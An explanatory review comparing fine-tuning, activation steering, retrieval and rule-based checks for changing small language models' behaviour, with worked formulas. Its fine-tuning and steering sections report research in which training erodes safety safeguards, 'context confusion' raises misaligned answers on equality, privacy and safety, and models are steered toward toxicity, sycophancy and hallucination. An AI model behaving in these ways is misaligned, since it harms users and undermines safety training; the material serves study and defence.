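# Retrieval and rule-based modules as alternatives to steering small language models

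## What does steering a small language model mean, and what can be added to it instead?

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves after its developer has finished building it, so that it follows a policy, adopts a certain manner, refuses some requests or keeps to a format. People do this by training the model further or by editing the numbers inside it while it runs. They can instead leave the model unchanged and add a collection of documents for it to draw on, or rules that limit, check or overrule its output. How far these additions can replace steering is an open question for small models, which can run on a phone, a laptop or one modest server.

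### What a language model computes

A language model is a function. Its input is the text so far, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely how likely that token is to come next:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produced, and a "4B" model has four billion of them. They stay the same from one request to the next. A model is frozen if nobody changes its weights.

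Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, break the computation into steps. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, which turn them into long lists of numbers that represent the context. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and unlike the weights they differ for every input. From the final activations the model computes a raw score zᵢ, the logit, for each token i in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

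P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. In the next step, called decoding, a program picks one token from this distribution. It then appends the token to the text and runs the whole function again. The prompt is everything the model receives before it produces its first token: the developer's instructions, the user's message and anything else the developer adds.

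### Five places to change the behaviour

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on a small model. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery and only store credit after that. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle 41 days after delivery. The shop's policy isn't in the model's training data, so the model will tend to produce what support staff usually write, which may well include promising a refund.

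The shop could start with the weights. It collects sample conversations with the right replies and fine-tunes the model on them, which means running further training so that the tokens of those replies become more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each original weight matrix W frozen and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

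W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W. If the training works, the assistant offers the kettle's owner store credit with no policy text in its prompt. If the shop later shortens the period to 14 days, it has to repeat the training.

It could also intervene on the activations. While the model runs, the shop adds a vector v to the activations h at some layer, with a number α setting the strength:

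h′ = h + αv

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to find v. A common one is to run the model on contrasting texts and take the average difference between its activations. The shop might contrast firm replies to refund requests with yielding ones. Adding v should then make the assistant firmer. But it is hard to see how such a direction could encode "30 days", and the assistant would also be firmer with a customer who writes on day 12 and is owed her money.

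The prompt offers a more direct way to get the number 30 in front of the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program takes the customer's message q, finds the relevant passage d in a datastore (the searchable collection, here the shop's policy documents) and puts it in the prompt:

p(xₜ | d, q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Retrieval adds text to the model's input but leaves the function and its weights unchanged. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to instructions or examples in its prompt without any weight update. It can fail because the search returns the wrong passage or because the model misuses the right one. To isolate the second kind of failure, researchers often skip the search and supply an oracle passage, one they know or assume to contain the answer.

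Decoding is the next place. Before the program picks a token, it can forbid all the tokens that would break a given grammar or schema:

zᵢ = −∞ for every token i outside the permitted set

Since exp(−∞) is zero, a forbidden token cannot be chosen, and the permitted tokens share all the probability. This is called constrained decoding. The shop could make the assistant fill in a record whose "decision" field accepts only "refund", "credit" or "ask a colleague". The assistant then cannot enter a fourth option, such as a refund plus a voucher, but it can still enter "refund" on day 41.

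That leaves the program around the model, which is ordinary software and can hold ordinary rules. The simplest arrangement is a check C on the model's draft:

reply = draft if C(draft, facts) is true, otherwise a fallback

The program reads the delivery date from the order database, calculates that 41 days have passed and blocks any draft that promises money. The shop can also reverse the order, so that the rules decide first and the model only words the decision. A rule engine is a program that derives conclusions from explicit rules and recorded facts, and a hybrid is a system that divides the work between a rule engine and a language model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of models that operate other software, covers validators like the shop's and a related arrangement where a small model handles requests by default and a larger one takes over when the small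 one is uncertain.

### What "steering" refers to

In everyday use, steering a model means deliberately changing its behaviour in any way, and fine-tuning is the standard method. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. Ostermann and colleagues, for example, reserve it for interventions on activations and distinguish it from fine-tuning and prompting. The term "training-based steering" refers to changing the weights or a trained adapter such as BA through fine-tuning, training on people's preferences or reinforcement learning, while "activation steering" refers to changing activations and leaving the weights as they are.

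Activation steering still requires software that exposes the model's layers while they run, so someone who rents a model through a service that returns only text cannot use it. Retrieval and outside checks work with or without that access. Constrained decoding falls in between, because it needs control over the token scores but not the layers.

The definition of steering varies somewhat between papers. Ostermann and colleagues count representation fine-tuning as steering because it acts on activations, although it learns its interventions through gradient-based training, much as LoRA does. Xia and Deng use "steering" for an intervention at decoding. They compute the next-token probabilities with and without an instruction in the prompt and exaggerate the difference, without changing weights or activations.

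The main ways to change a small model's behaviour are to train it or to add something to it. Activation steering is a third option, though less common so far. Ostermann and colleagues searched the 2025 abstracts of the main computational linguistics conferences for keywords and found 543 papers that mention fine-tuning and 128 that mention steering. Keyword counts are crude, since a paper can mention fine-tuning without being about it, but the gap is wide.

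### What counts as small in 2026

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a model into a phone app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters, while *David vs. Goliath* (2025), on hardware design, includes models of up to 20 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites two ranges from earlier work, 100 million to 5 billion and 1 to 9 billion, and reserves the word "tiny" for models below 3 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters.

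If a small model is defined by the device it can run on, the size limit rises whenever compression improves. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 GB. PrismML, in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), reports compressing such a model to just over one bit per weight and 3.9 GB, which the company says fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. The Indian Express, in *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), called a 30-billion-parameter model small because it runs on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. These models are outliers for now. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones support models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight. A ceiling of roughly ten billion parameters is a workable convention for "small".

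Several current open models fall under it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series has versions with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis, in *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 4B version needs about 3 GB of memory at 4 bits and the 9B about 6 GB. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and its launch post, *Gemma 4*, presents the two smallest versions, E2B and E4B, as models for mobile devices. They have 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters; large lookup tables bring the totals to 5.1 and 8 billion. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud launched Olala mini, with 7 billion parameters. The company says it runs at 50 tokens per second on a standard desktop processor, as reported in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. Just before the launch, Lautier noted in *OVHcloud sort Olala, une IA open source* that no benchmark scores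 had appeared yet.

Small models store fewer facts, which is the first reason size affects the choice of method. On a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 4B answered 12.8% of questions correctly and the 9B model answered 14.7%. Of the questions they did not get right, both models answered about four in five wrongly instead of declining. The article gives no score for a larger model on the same test, so it doesn't show how much of this poor recall is due to size. Either way, a model like this is an unreliable source for facts such as a refund period.

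Small models are also worse at using long prompts, which counts against the obvious remedy of putting more text in the prompt. The advertised limits are 128,000 tokens for the small Gemma 4 models and 262,000 for Qwen3.5, but models may not use that much text reliably. Google DeepMind's model card reports a test in which a model must pick out the right item among eight similar ones scattered through 128,000 tokens of text. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.4%, the 12B 43.4%, E4B 25.4% and E2B 19.1%. These are the developer's own figures, and a policy paragraph is a tiny fraction of that length, so they do not prove that a small model will misread one page. Size is also not the only factor, since the previous generation's 27B model scored only 13.5%.

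Small models also differ from large ones in the kinds of errors they make. *Less Is More* describes small models that translate a structured record's field names into the output language, or fill a valid record with wrong values. It argues that these failures call for different engineering from that used with large cloud models.

However, small models are cheap to train, and their owners often have the weights on their own disks. All the models just named have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Qwen's model card for the 2B version lists task-specific fine-tuning among the intended uses. The owner of a small open model can choose from all five places, whereas a company that rents a large closed model may be able to change only the prompt and the surrounding program. Retrieval and rules therefore have to improve on a form of training that owners of small models can readily do.

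### Criteria for comparing the methods

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging ways of adapting a model, and rate the main methods on each. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality. A minus means that studies systematically report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. The second column covers full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. The last column covers steering vectors derived from contrasting texts.

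| Criterion | What it asks | Prompting | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does behaviour stay stable across repeated runs and rewordings? | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | Does the change carry over to situations absent from training? | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Does everything else stay as it was? | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Is it cheap to train and run? | + | − | + | + |
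| Data efficiency | Do a few examples suffice? | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Do several changes work together? | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and evaluate? | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Can one undo it without lasting effects? | + | − | + | + |

Much of the usual case against training, that it is expensive and permanent, applies to full fine-tuning but less to LoRA. With LoRA, the shop can get its old model back by deleting B and A.

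The ratings summarise published evidence from many separate studies, not a single experiment that ran all the methods on the same models and tasks. Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". Some are debatable given the paper's own text. For example, LoRA gets a plus for composability in the table, but the main text says that combining several LoRA modules cleanly "remains challenging". The ratings also do not separate small models from large ones.

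The table has no column for retrieval, constrained decoding or rules. Prompting is the closest match to retrieval, because retrieved text reaches the model through the prompt. Prompting's zero for reliability is therefore a reason to be cautious about retrieval too. But that rating assumes the right text is already in the prompt, so it doesn't account for search errors. If a shop's search program returns last year's refund policy, the model will give a wrong answer even if it reads the passage correctly.

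## How well do fine-tuning and activation steering work on small models?

Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can change how a small model writes, so it is a strong baseline for retrieval and rules to beat. Its main weakness is that it can also cause unintended changes in other behaviour. Activation steering can work with less data, but written instructions have usually done better than steering in direct comparisons on small models.

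### One fine-tuning run, step by step

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for a small LoRA run on Gemma-2-2B, an older Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The run was meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question.

To create the data, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 72 instructions twice for each concept, once with the concept and once without it. The LoRA run used only the 72 answers that contained the concept. For the shop with the refund policy, the equivalent would be 72 customer messages with the right replies.

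Next comes the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing those replies. For a prompt x and a desired reply y of n tokens, it is

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Suppose the desired reply begins "We can offer you store credit", and after "offer you" the model gives "store" a probability of 5%. That token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the summed loss. At a probability of 90%, it would add only 0.1. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, and the average loss on the training replies fell from 3.99 to 0.94. If those are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 2% to 39%.

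The training program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each trainable number, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With LoRA, the trainable numbers are the entries of B and A. Yang and colleagues attached these matrices at four of the model's 26 layers with a rank of 4, meaning that B had four columns and A had four rows. The program made one update per 36 examples, so 24 passes through the 72 examples gave 48 updates, which is tiny compared with the training that produced the model.

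The last step is to test the model on new prompts, because a falling loss only shows that it imitates replies it has already seen. Yang and colleagues gave the model ten new instructions per concept, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, was relevant to the instruction and was fluent. The researchers also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests to see what else had changed.

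### What fine-tuning does well

LoRA did well at the narrow task of bringing a set concept into every answer. In a test on 50 concepts, it raised Gemma-2-2B's concept score by 1.08 points out of a possible 2 and lowered fluency by only 0.03. The gain was similar, at 1.12 points, when Yang and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

Format and register also follow the training data closely. Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on short, matter-of-fact answers about keeping research data. They then asked whether a smart-home service should get consent before storing background noise from people's homes. The original model opened with "What a fascinating question!" and gave a numbered list of reasons to ask for consent. The fine-tuned model wrote a plain paragraph with no greeting or list, in the same clipped style as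 its training answers. This is one transcript and not a measurement, but it shows the kind of change an owner usually wants from fine-tuning.

It also shows the problem. The new answer skipped the question of consent and advised the company to keep the recordings.

### What else changes

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do. In the 50-concept test, LoRA lowered the relevance of Gemma-2-2B's answers by 0.30 points out of 2. Full fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues could test on only 13 concepts, lowered it by 0.68. A prompt instruction written by a larger model lowered relevance by 0.11 and raised the concept score nearly as much as LoRA did (0.96 against 1.08).

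Some of that loss comes from the data. The template for the training answers told DeepSeek to relate them to the concept even if the overall meaning was "not fully coherent". A model trained on answers that wander off the point will do the same. A model trained on clean examples might lose less, but training still copies the flaws of its data along with the intended behaviour.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, a finding that Bakman and colleagues trace to a 2024 report by Qi and colleagues. The usual explanation is forgetting, in which the new training partly overwrites the safeguards from earlier training. Later studies made the effect stronger by choosing harmless examples that were unusual or whose representations inside the model resembled those of harmful ones. A common remedy is to mix safety examples into the training data,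 which earlier work found reduces the damage.

Training a model on misbehaviour in one narrow area can also make it misbehave in many others, an effect that Betley and colleagues described in 2025 as "emergent misalignment". Owners can guard against this by checking the training data for bad examples. The 2026 study by Bakman and colleagues is more troubling because its data would have passed that check.

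### When good examples teach bad behaviour

The study starts from the fact that the same advice can be right in one setting and wrong in another. A farmer may sensibly choose animals by sex, but an employer may not choose staff that way. Bakman and colleagues built three pairs of domains on this pattern:

- Training on sex-based selection in animal breeding, then testing on equality between people.
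- Training on keeping and sharing research data, then testing on the privacy of users' data.
- Training on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, then testing on safety advice for humans.

For each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training questions with answers and 1,000 test questions. The researchers removed the training answers, generally under 1%, that an AI judge considered misaligned, meaning in conflict with human values or norms. They then fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the judge scored the models' test answers from 0 to 100, with 70 or more counting as misaligned. They ran each experiment three times. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training, on test questions from the same domain as the training data.

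| Model | Equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The rate rose in all twelve cases, an effect Bakman and colleagues call context confusion. Shared wording alone does not explain it, since rates on the equality and privacy questions stayed well above their starting level after a model reworded the questions.

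General safety tests would probably miss this problem. On a standard set of questions for detecting emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The usual remedy of adding general safety examples did not work reliably either. Even 4,000 of them, four times the amount of task data, left the privacy problem largely in place. Aligned examples from the affected domain worked much better. Adding 50 brought the privacy rate back to its original level, and 25 were enough for equality.

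The researchers also tried to repair the fine-tuned models by changing only the prompt. A general instruction to pay attention to context lowered the privacy rate by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes made the other two problems worse, particularly in the Llama models. Putting 2 to 32 aligned question-and-answer examples from the affected domain in the prompt, with a different set for each question, removed the effect almost completely, except in Llama-3-8B on the equality questions.

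So text in the prompt can undo damage done by training, which is encouraging for retrieval. But the developer has to know which domain needs the examples, and the study gives no way to identify it in advance. The study also omits the most relevant comparison, which is to put the animal-breeding examples in the prompt of a model without that training and then ask about hiring, so the experiments don't show whether in-context examples can also cause this confusion.

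The test questions deliberately mirrored the training questions, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in an ordinary fine-tuning project. To check for the effect in existing data, Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, whose answers involve choosing between options such as vehicles. Training on these increased unfair choices between groups of people more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. Similarly, a shop's assistant trained to turn down late refund requests might also turn down a customer whose kettle is dangerous.

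The researchers propose that the original model already represents questions from the training and test domains similarly, so training shifts the activations for both in a similar direction and the trained behaviour carries over. To test this, they calculated the average shift on the training questions and added it to the original model's activations. The model began to give misaligned answers to the test questions, far more often than when they added a random vector. In this case, at least, fine-tuning acted partly like an unintended steering vector.

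### How to compute a steering vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrate the contrasting-texts method with the example of honesty. The question is "Is the sky often blue?", the honest answer is "Yes" and the dishonest one is "No". The researcher runs the model once with each answer attached and records the activations at the answer token in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N such pairs:

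v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) is the model's activations for question xᵢ with the answer that shows the behaviour, and h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) is its activations for the same question with the opposite answer. The pairs can also be contrasting prompts. In that case, the researcher runs each question twice, first preceded by an instruction to show the behaviour and then by an instruction to avoid it, and records the activations just before the model answers.

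Averaging the differences between paired activations keeps what the pairs have in common. If activations were two numbers long and two pairs had the differences (2, 1) and (4, −1), the average would be (3, 0), because the second numbers cancel out. Adding a third pair with the difference (−3, 2) would shrink the average to (1, 0.67), which points the wrong way for that pair. The same thing can happen with real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

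### Vectors that push the wrong way

Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 training examples and 500 test questions for each. With and without steering, they measured the gap between the two answers, defined as the logit of the desired answer minus that of the opposite answer. Steering moved the average gap in the intended direction, but it moved the gap the wrong way on roughly a third of the questions.

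They tried seven ways of building the contrasting texts, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly better than the rest. Braun's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering moved 29% to 43% of questions in the wrong direction, depending on how he built the vector. That share varied much more with the behaviour being steered, from 3% for the most reliable to 50% for the least.

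Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate groups. Both can be measured before any steering, so an owner can test a behaviour with little effort and drop it early. The study covers only one model, from 2023, and only multiple-choice questions. Even when steering lowers the probability of the desired option, the answer may not change, because that option can still be the most likely.

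An average effect isn't good enough for the shop. If a steering vector for firmness makes replies firmer overall but softer for one customer in three, the model may promise those customers things that the policy doesn't allow.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on the same tasks, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with two sets of 500 concepts for each model. The task was again to bring a concept into the answer to an unrelated instruction. Methods that needed training data used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

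The score combines the three ratings for concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2, through their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so an unreadable answer scores zero even if it is full of the concept. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. The figures below are averages over the two concept sets.

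| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not run |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are forms of representation fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1 learns only one direction per concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, each of which can be used as a steering vector.

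Prompting ranked first overall and fine-tuning second. The simple vector from the previous section performed much worse, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept. On the 2B model, however, prompting and LoReFT performed equally well.

GPT-4o-mini produced the ratings. They had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between humans, but that check involved only five people. The task also requires a model to mention a bridge in every answer, which few owners want, and a good score on it does not show that a method can apply a refund rule.

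### Damage to general ability

AxBench tests for side effects only by checking relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to 23 methods on the same two models and averaged eleven measures of damage, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No activation steering method produced a stronger effect than the prompt without also doing more damage. This result held for more than 99% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, it held for 89% of weightings on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B.

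The best steering methods now work well. A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt at every layer, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B. These gains were larger than those from prompting, but A-PSR also did more damage to the output. An average-difference vector performed poorly on this test. On the 2B model, it raised the concept score by only 0.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks.

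Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether choosing the steering strength carefully can keep the damage small. The study covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, for 56 cases in all. For each case, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests within a limit. He then fixed that strength and checked it on new questions.

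With a limit of one percentage point, no steering was the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24, only nine kept both their effect and the model's accuracy on the new questions. A limit of three points worked better, with 40 of 55 passing. Raj notes that the results under the strictest limit may partly reflect statistical noise, because he required strong evidence that accuracy had held up.

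Even the settings chosen under the three-point limit harmed abilities that the limit did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. This figure is rough, since each test had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear drop. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%.

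Results from multiple-choice questions also carried over poorly to free writing. Steering did change sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as intended. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy scored 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, so the attempt to reduce invented content slightly increased it. Some steered versions of Llama 3.1 also produced text that never ended.

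### Are small models harder to steer?

The AxBench scores give little support to the idea that steering works worse on smaller models. The average-difference vector did equally badly on both Gemma models, and ReFT-r1 did slightly better on the smaller one. The reason to expect worse results is that a smaller model represents its concepts with fewer numbers, so a push along one direction might disturb more of the others.

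A comparison with a wider gap in size suggests the opposite. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model, towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source text. They computed the vector in four ways, tested ten strengths, and judged the answers on success, coherence and variety. The 7B model consistently gave better steering results, which surprised the researchers.

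This result comes from one pair of models, and all four targets were things that safety training tries to prevent. The larger model may have resisted them better, which would make a small model's steerability partly a weakness. Steering is also not necessarily easy at 7B. Deshpande and colleagues used steered text to train detectors of bad outputs, and only 41 of their 136 steering configurations gave a better detector than text from prompting.

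Fine-tuning provides some evidence of interference in the smallest models. When Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on descriptions of dangerous acts, its rate of misaligned answers about privacy, an unrelated subject, rose from 2.4% to 13.0%. The rate rose from 2.2% to 7.3% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 1.0% to 4.0% in Qwen3-4B, which is nearly as small as the 3B Llama. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size.

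On AxBench, prompting scored about 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B, while LoReFT scored only 8% higher and LoRA scored slightly lower. The two models were tested on different lists of concepts, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that very small models struggle mainly with following text in their prompts, an ability that retrieval depends on.

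## How does retrieved text change the output of a model whose weights are fixed?

Retrieved text changes a frozen model's output because it is added to the prompt, and the model's attention layers carry information from the prompt into the activations that determine the next token. A less common form of retrieval adjusts the output probabilities directly instead of adding text to the prompt.

### Finding the right passage

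Before any customer writes in, the shop splits its documents into passages. Long passages fill the prompt with irrelevant text, while short ones can lose their context. If a cut falls between the 30-day limit and the sentence about store credit, the search may return only part of the policy. Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap to reduce this risk.

Suppose the datastore holds three passages:

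- Refunds: "We refund any item within 30 days of delivery and give store credit after 30 days."
- Kettle care: "Descale the kettle every 60 days and never fill the kettle above the line."
- Delivery: "Standard delivery takes three working days."

The shop's software then builds an index. For word search, the index lists every word with the passages that contain it. For search by meaning, a second model (the encoder) turns each passage into a vector called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors.

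The kettle's owner now asks, "Can I get a refund on my kettle after 41 days?" The search program drops the common words and keeps "refund", "kettle", "41" and "days". A standard formula for scoring a passage D against such a query Q is BM25:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the query's words, and f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in the passage D. Each repetition raises the score by less than the one before, and k₁ sets how quickly the gain levels off. |D| is the passage's length in words and L is the average passage length. A longer passage needs more matches to reach the same score, and b controls how much length matters. Typical values are 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

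IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. "Refund" and "kettle" each occur in one of the three passages, so each has an IDF of 0.981. "Days" occurs in all three, so its IDF is only 0.134. With k₁ = 1.2 and an average length of 12 words, "refund" adds 0.981 × 2.2 / 2.5 = 0.863 to the score of the refund passage. "41" adds nothing because no passage contains it. The full scores are as follows:

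| Passage | Length | "refund" | "kettle" | "days" | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 16 | 0.863 | 0 | 0.168 | 1.031 |
| Kettle care | 14 | 0 | 1.288 | 0.125 | 1.413 |
| Delivery | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The descaling instructions score highest because they mention the kettle twice. If the customer had asked for her "money back", the refund passage would have scored only 0.168, the same as the passage on delivery times.

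Embedding search compares vectors instead of words, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the encoder turns the message into (6, 3, 2), the refund passage into (8, 1, 4), the kettle passage into (1, 3, 0) and the delivery passage into (1, 0, 3). The cosine between the message and the refund passage is 59 / (7 × 9) = 0.94. The kettle and delivery passages score 0.68 and 0.54, so the refund passage now comes first.

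Embeddings can blur exact details such as model numbers, so many systems combine both kinds of search. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, use this weighted average:

s = (1 − β) · (c + 1) / 2 + β · t

Here c is the cosine between the embeddings, and t is the cosine between two lists of word counts in which rare words weigh more. Adding 1 to c and halving the result puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much weight the exact words get.

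The program then takes the k passages with the highest scores. With BM25 and k = 1, the shop's assistant would receive only the descaling instructions. With k = 2, it would also receive the refund policy, which it doesn't need. Lu and colleagues used the top five Wikipedia passages in the standard retrieval system they built for comparison.

Finally, the program combines the chosen passages, the customer's message and an instruction to follow the policy into one prompt. The model then generates its reply token by token, as usual. No passage mentions day 41, so the model still has to compare 41 with 30, and a small model may fail at that even when the prompt contains the right passage.

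Most systems search once per request, but a program can also search while the model writes. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that ran a new BM25 search every four tokens, using the latest 32 tokens as the query.

### How the passage reaches the output

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give the standard calculation for one attention head, of which each layer has several. Three weight matrices turn the activations of each token j into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and the activations at the current position into a query q. The head then computes

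aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where d is the length of the key vectors. The output o is a weighted average of the values, and tokens whose keys match the query count for more.

A retrieved passage adds terms to both sums. Suppose each value is a single number and the customer's message consists of two tokens, each with a = 1 and v = 0. The output is then 0. If the passage adds a token with a = 6 and v = 1, the output becomes 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75, although the three matrices have not changed.

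An attention head can copy a detail from the passage, such as the word "credit", to the position where the model is about to write. Later layers can then combine the limit in the policy with the number of days in the message. The activations and next-token probabilities therefore differ from those for the question alone.

### Context as a steering vector

Adila, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, drew a connection between this process and activation steering in a 2026 blog post. In each layer, an MLP follows attention. This is a small network that processes each token's activations separately, so information from other tokens can enter the layer only through attention. If C is the retrieved text and h is the current token's activations, the text changes the attention output by

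Δ = Attn(C, h) − Attn(h)

Adding Δ to the attention output by hand, without the retrieved text, would give the same result from that layer. In this sense, Δ is a steering vector that the retrieved text produces.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a change to the weights could also have the same effect. Let a be the attention output without the text and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. In a simplified layer, the required change is

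ΔW = (WΔ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update, but the model never computes it, and its real weights stay fixed. For example, if W leaves its input unchanged, a = (1, 0) and Δ = (0, 1), then with the text in the prompt, the MLP receives (1, 1) and W outputs (1, 1). Without the text, the MLP receives (1, 0), and W + ΔW turns that into (1, 1) as well.

However, the update is right for only one token. If another token has a = (0, 2) and the text also shifts it by (0, 1), the correct result is (0, 3), but the same ΔW leaves it at (0, 2). Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed update can replace a piece of context exactly. They found one that approximates the context's effect for many inputs, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more inputs, up to 100. That test used a single-layer model trained on linear regression. They checked the exact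 formula on a ten-layer model for the same task, and it matched the effect of the context to about one part in a million.

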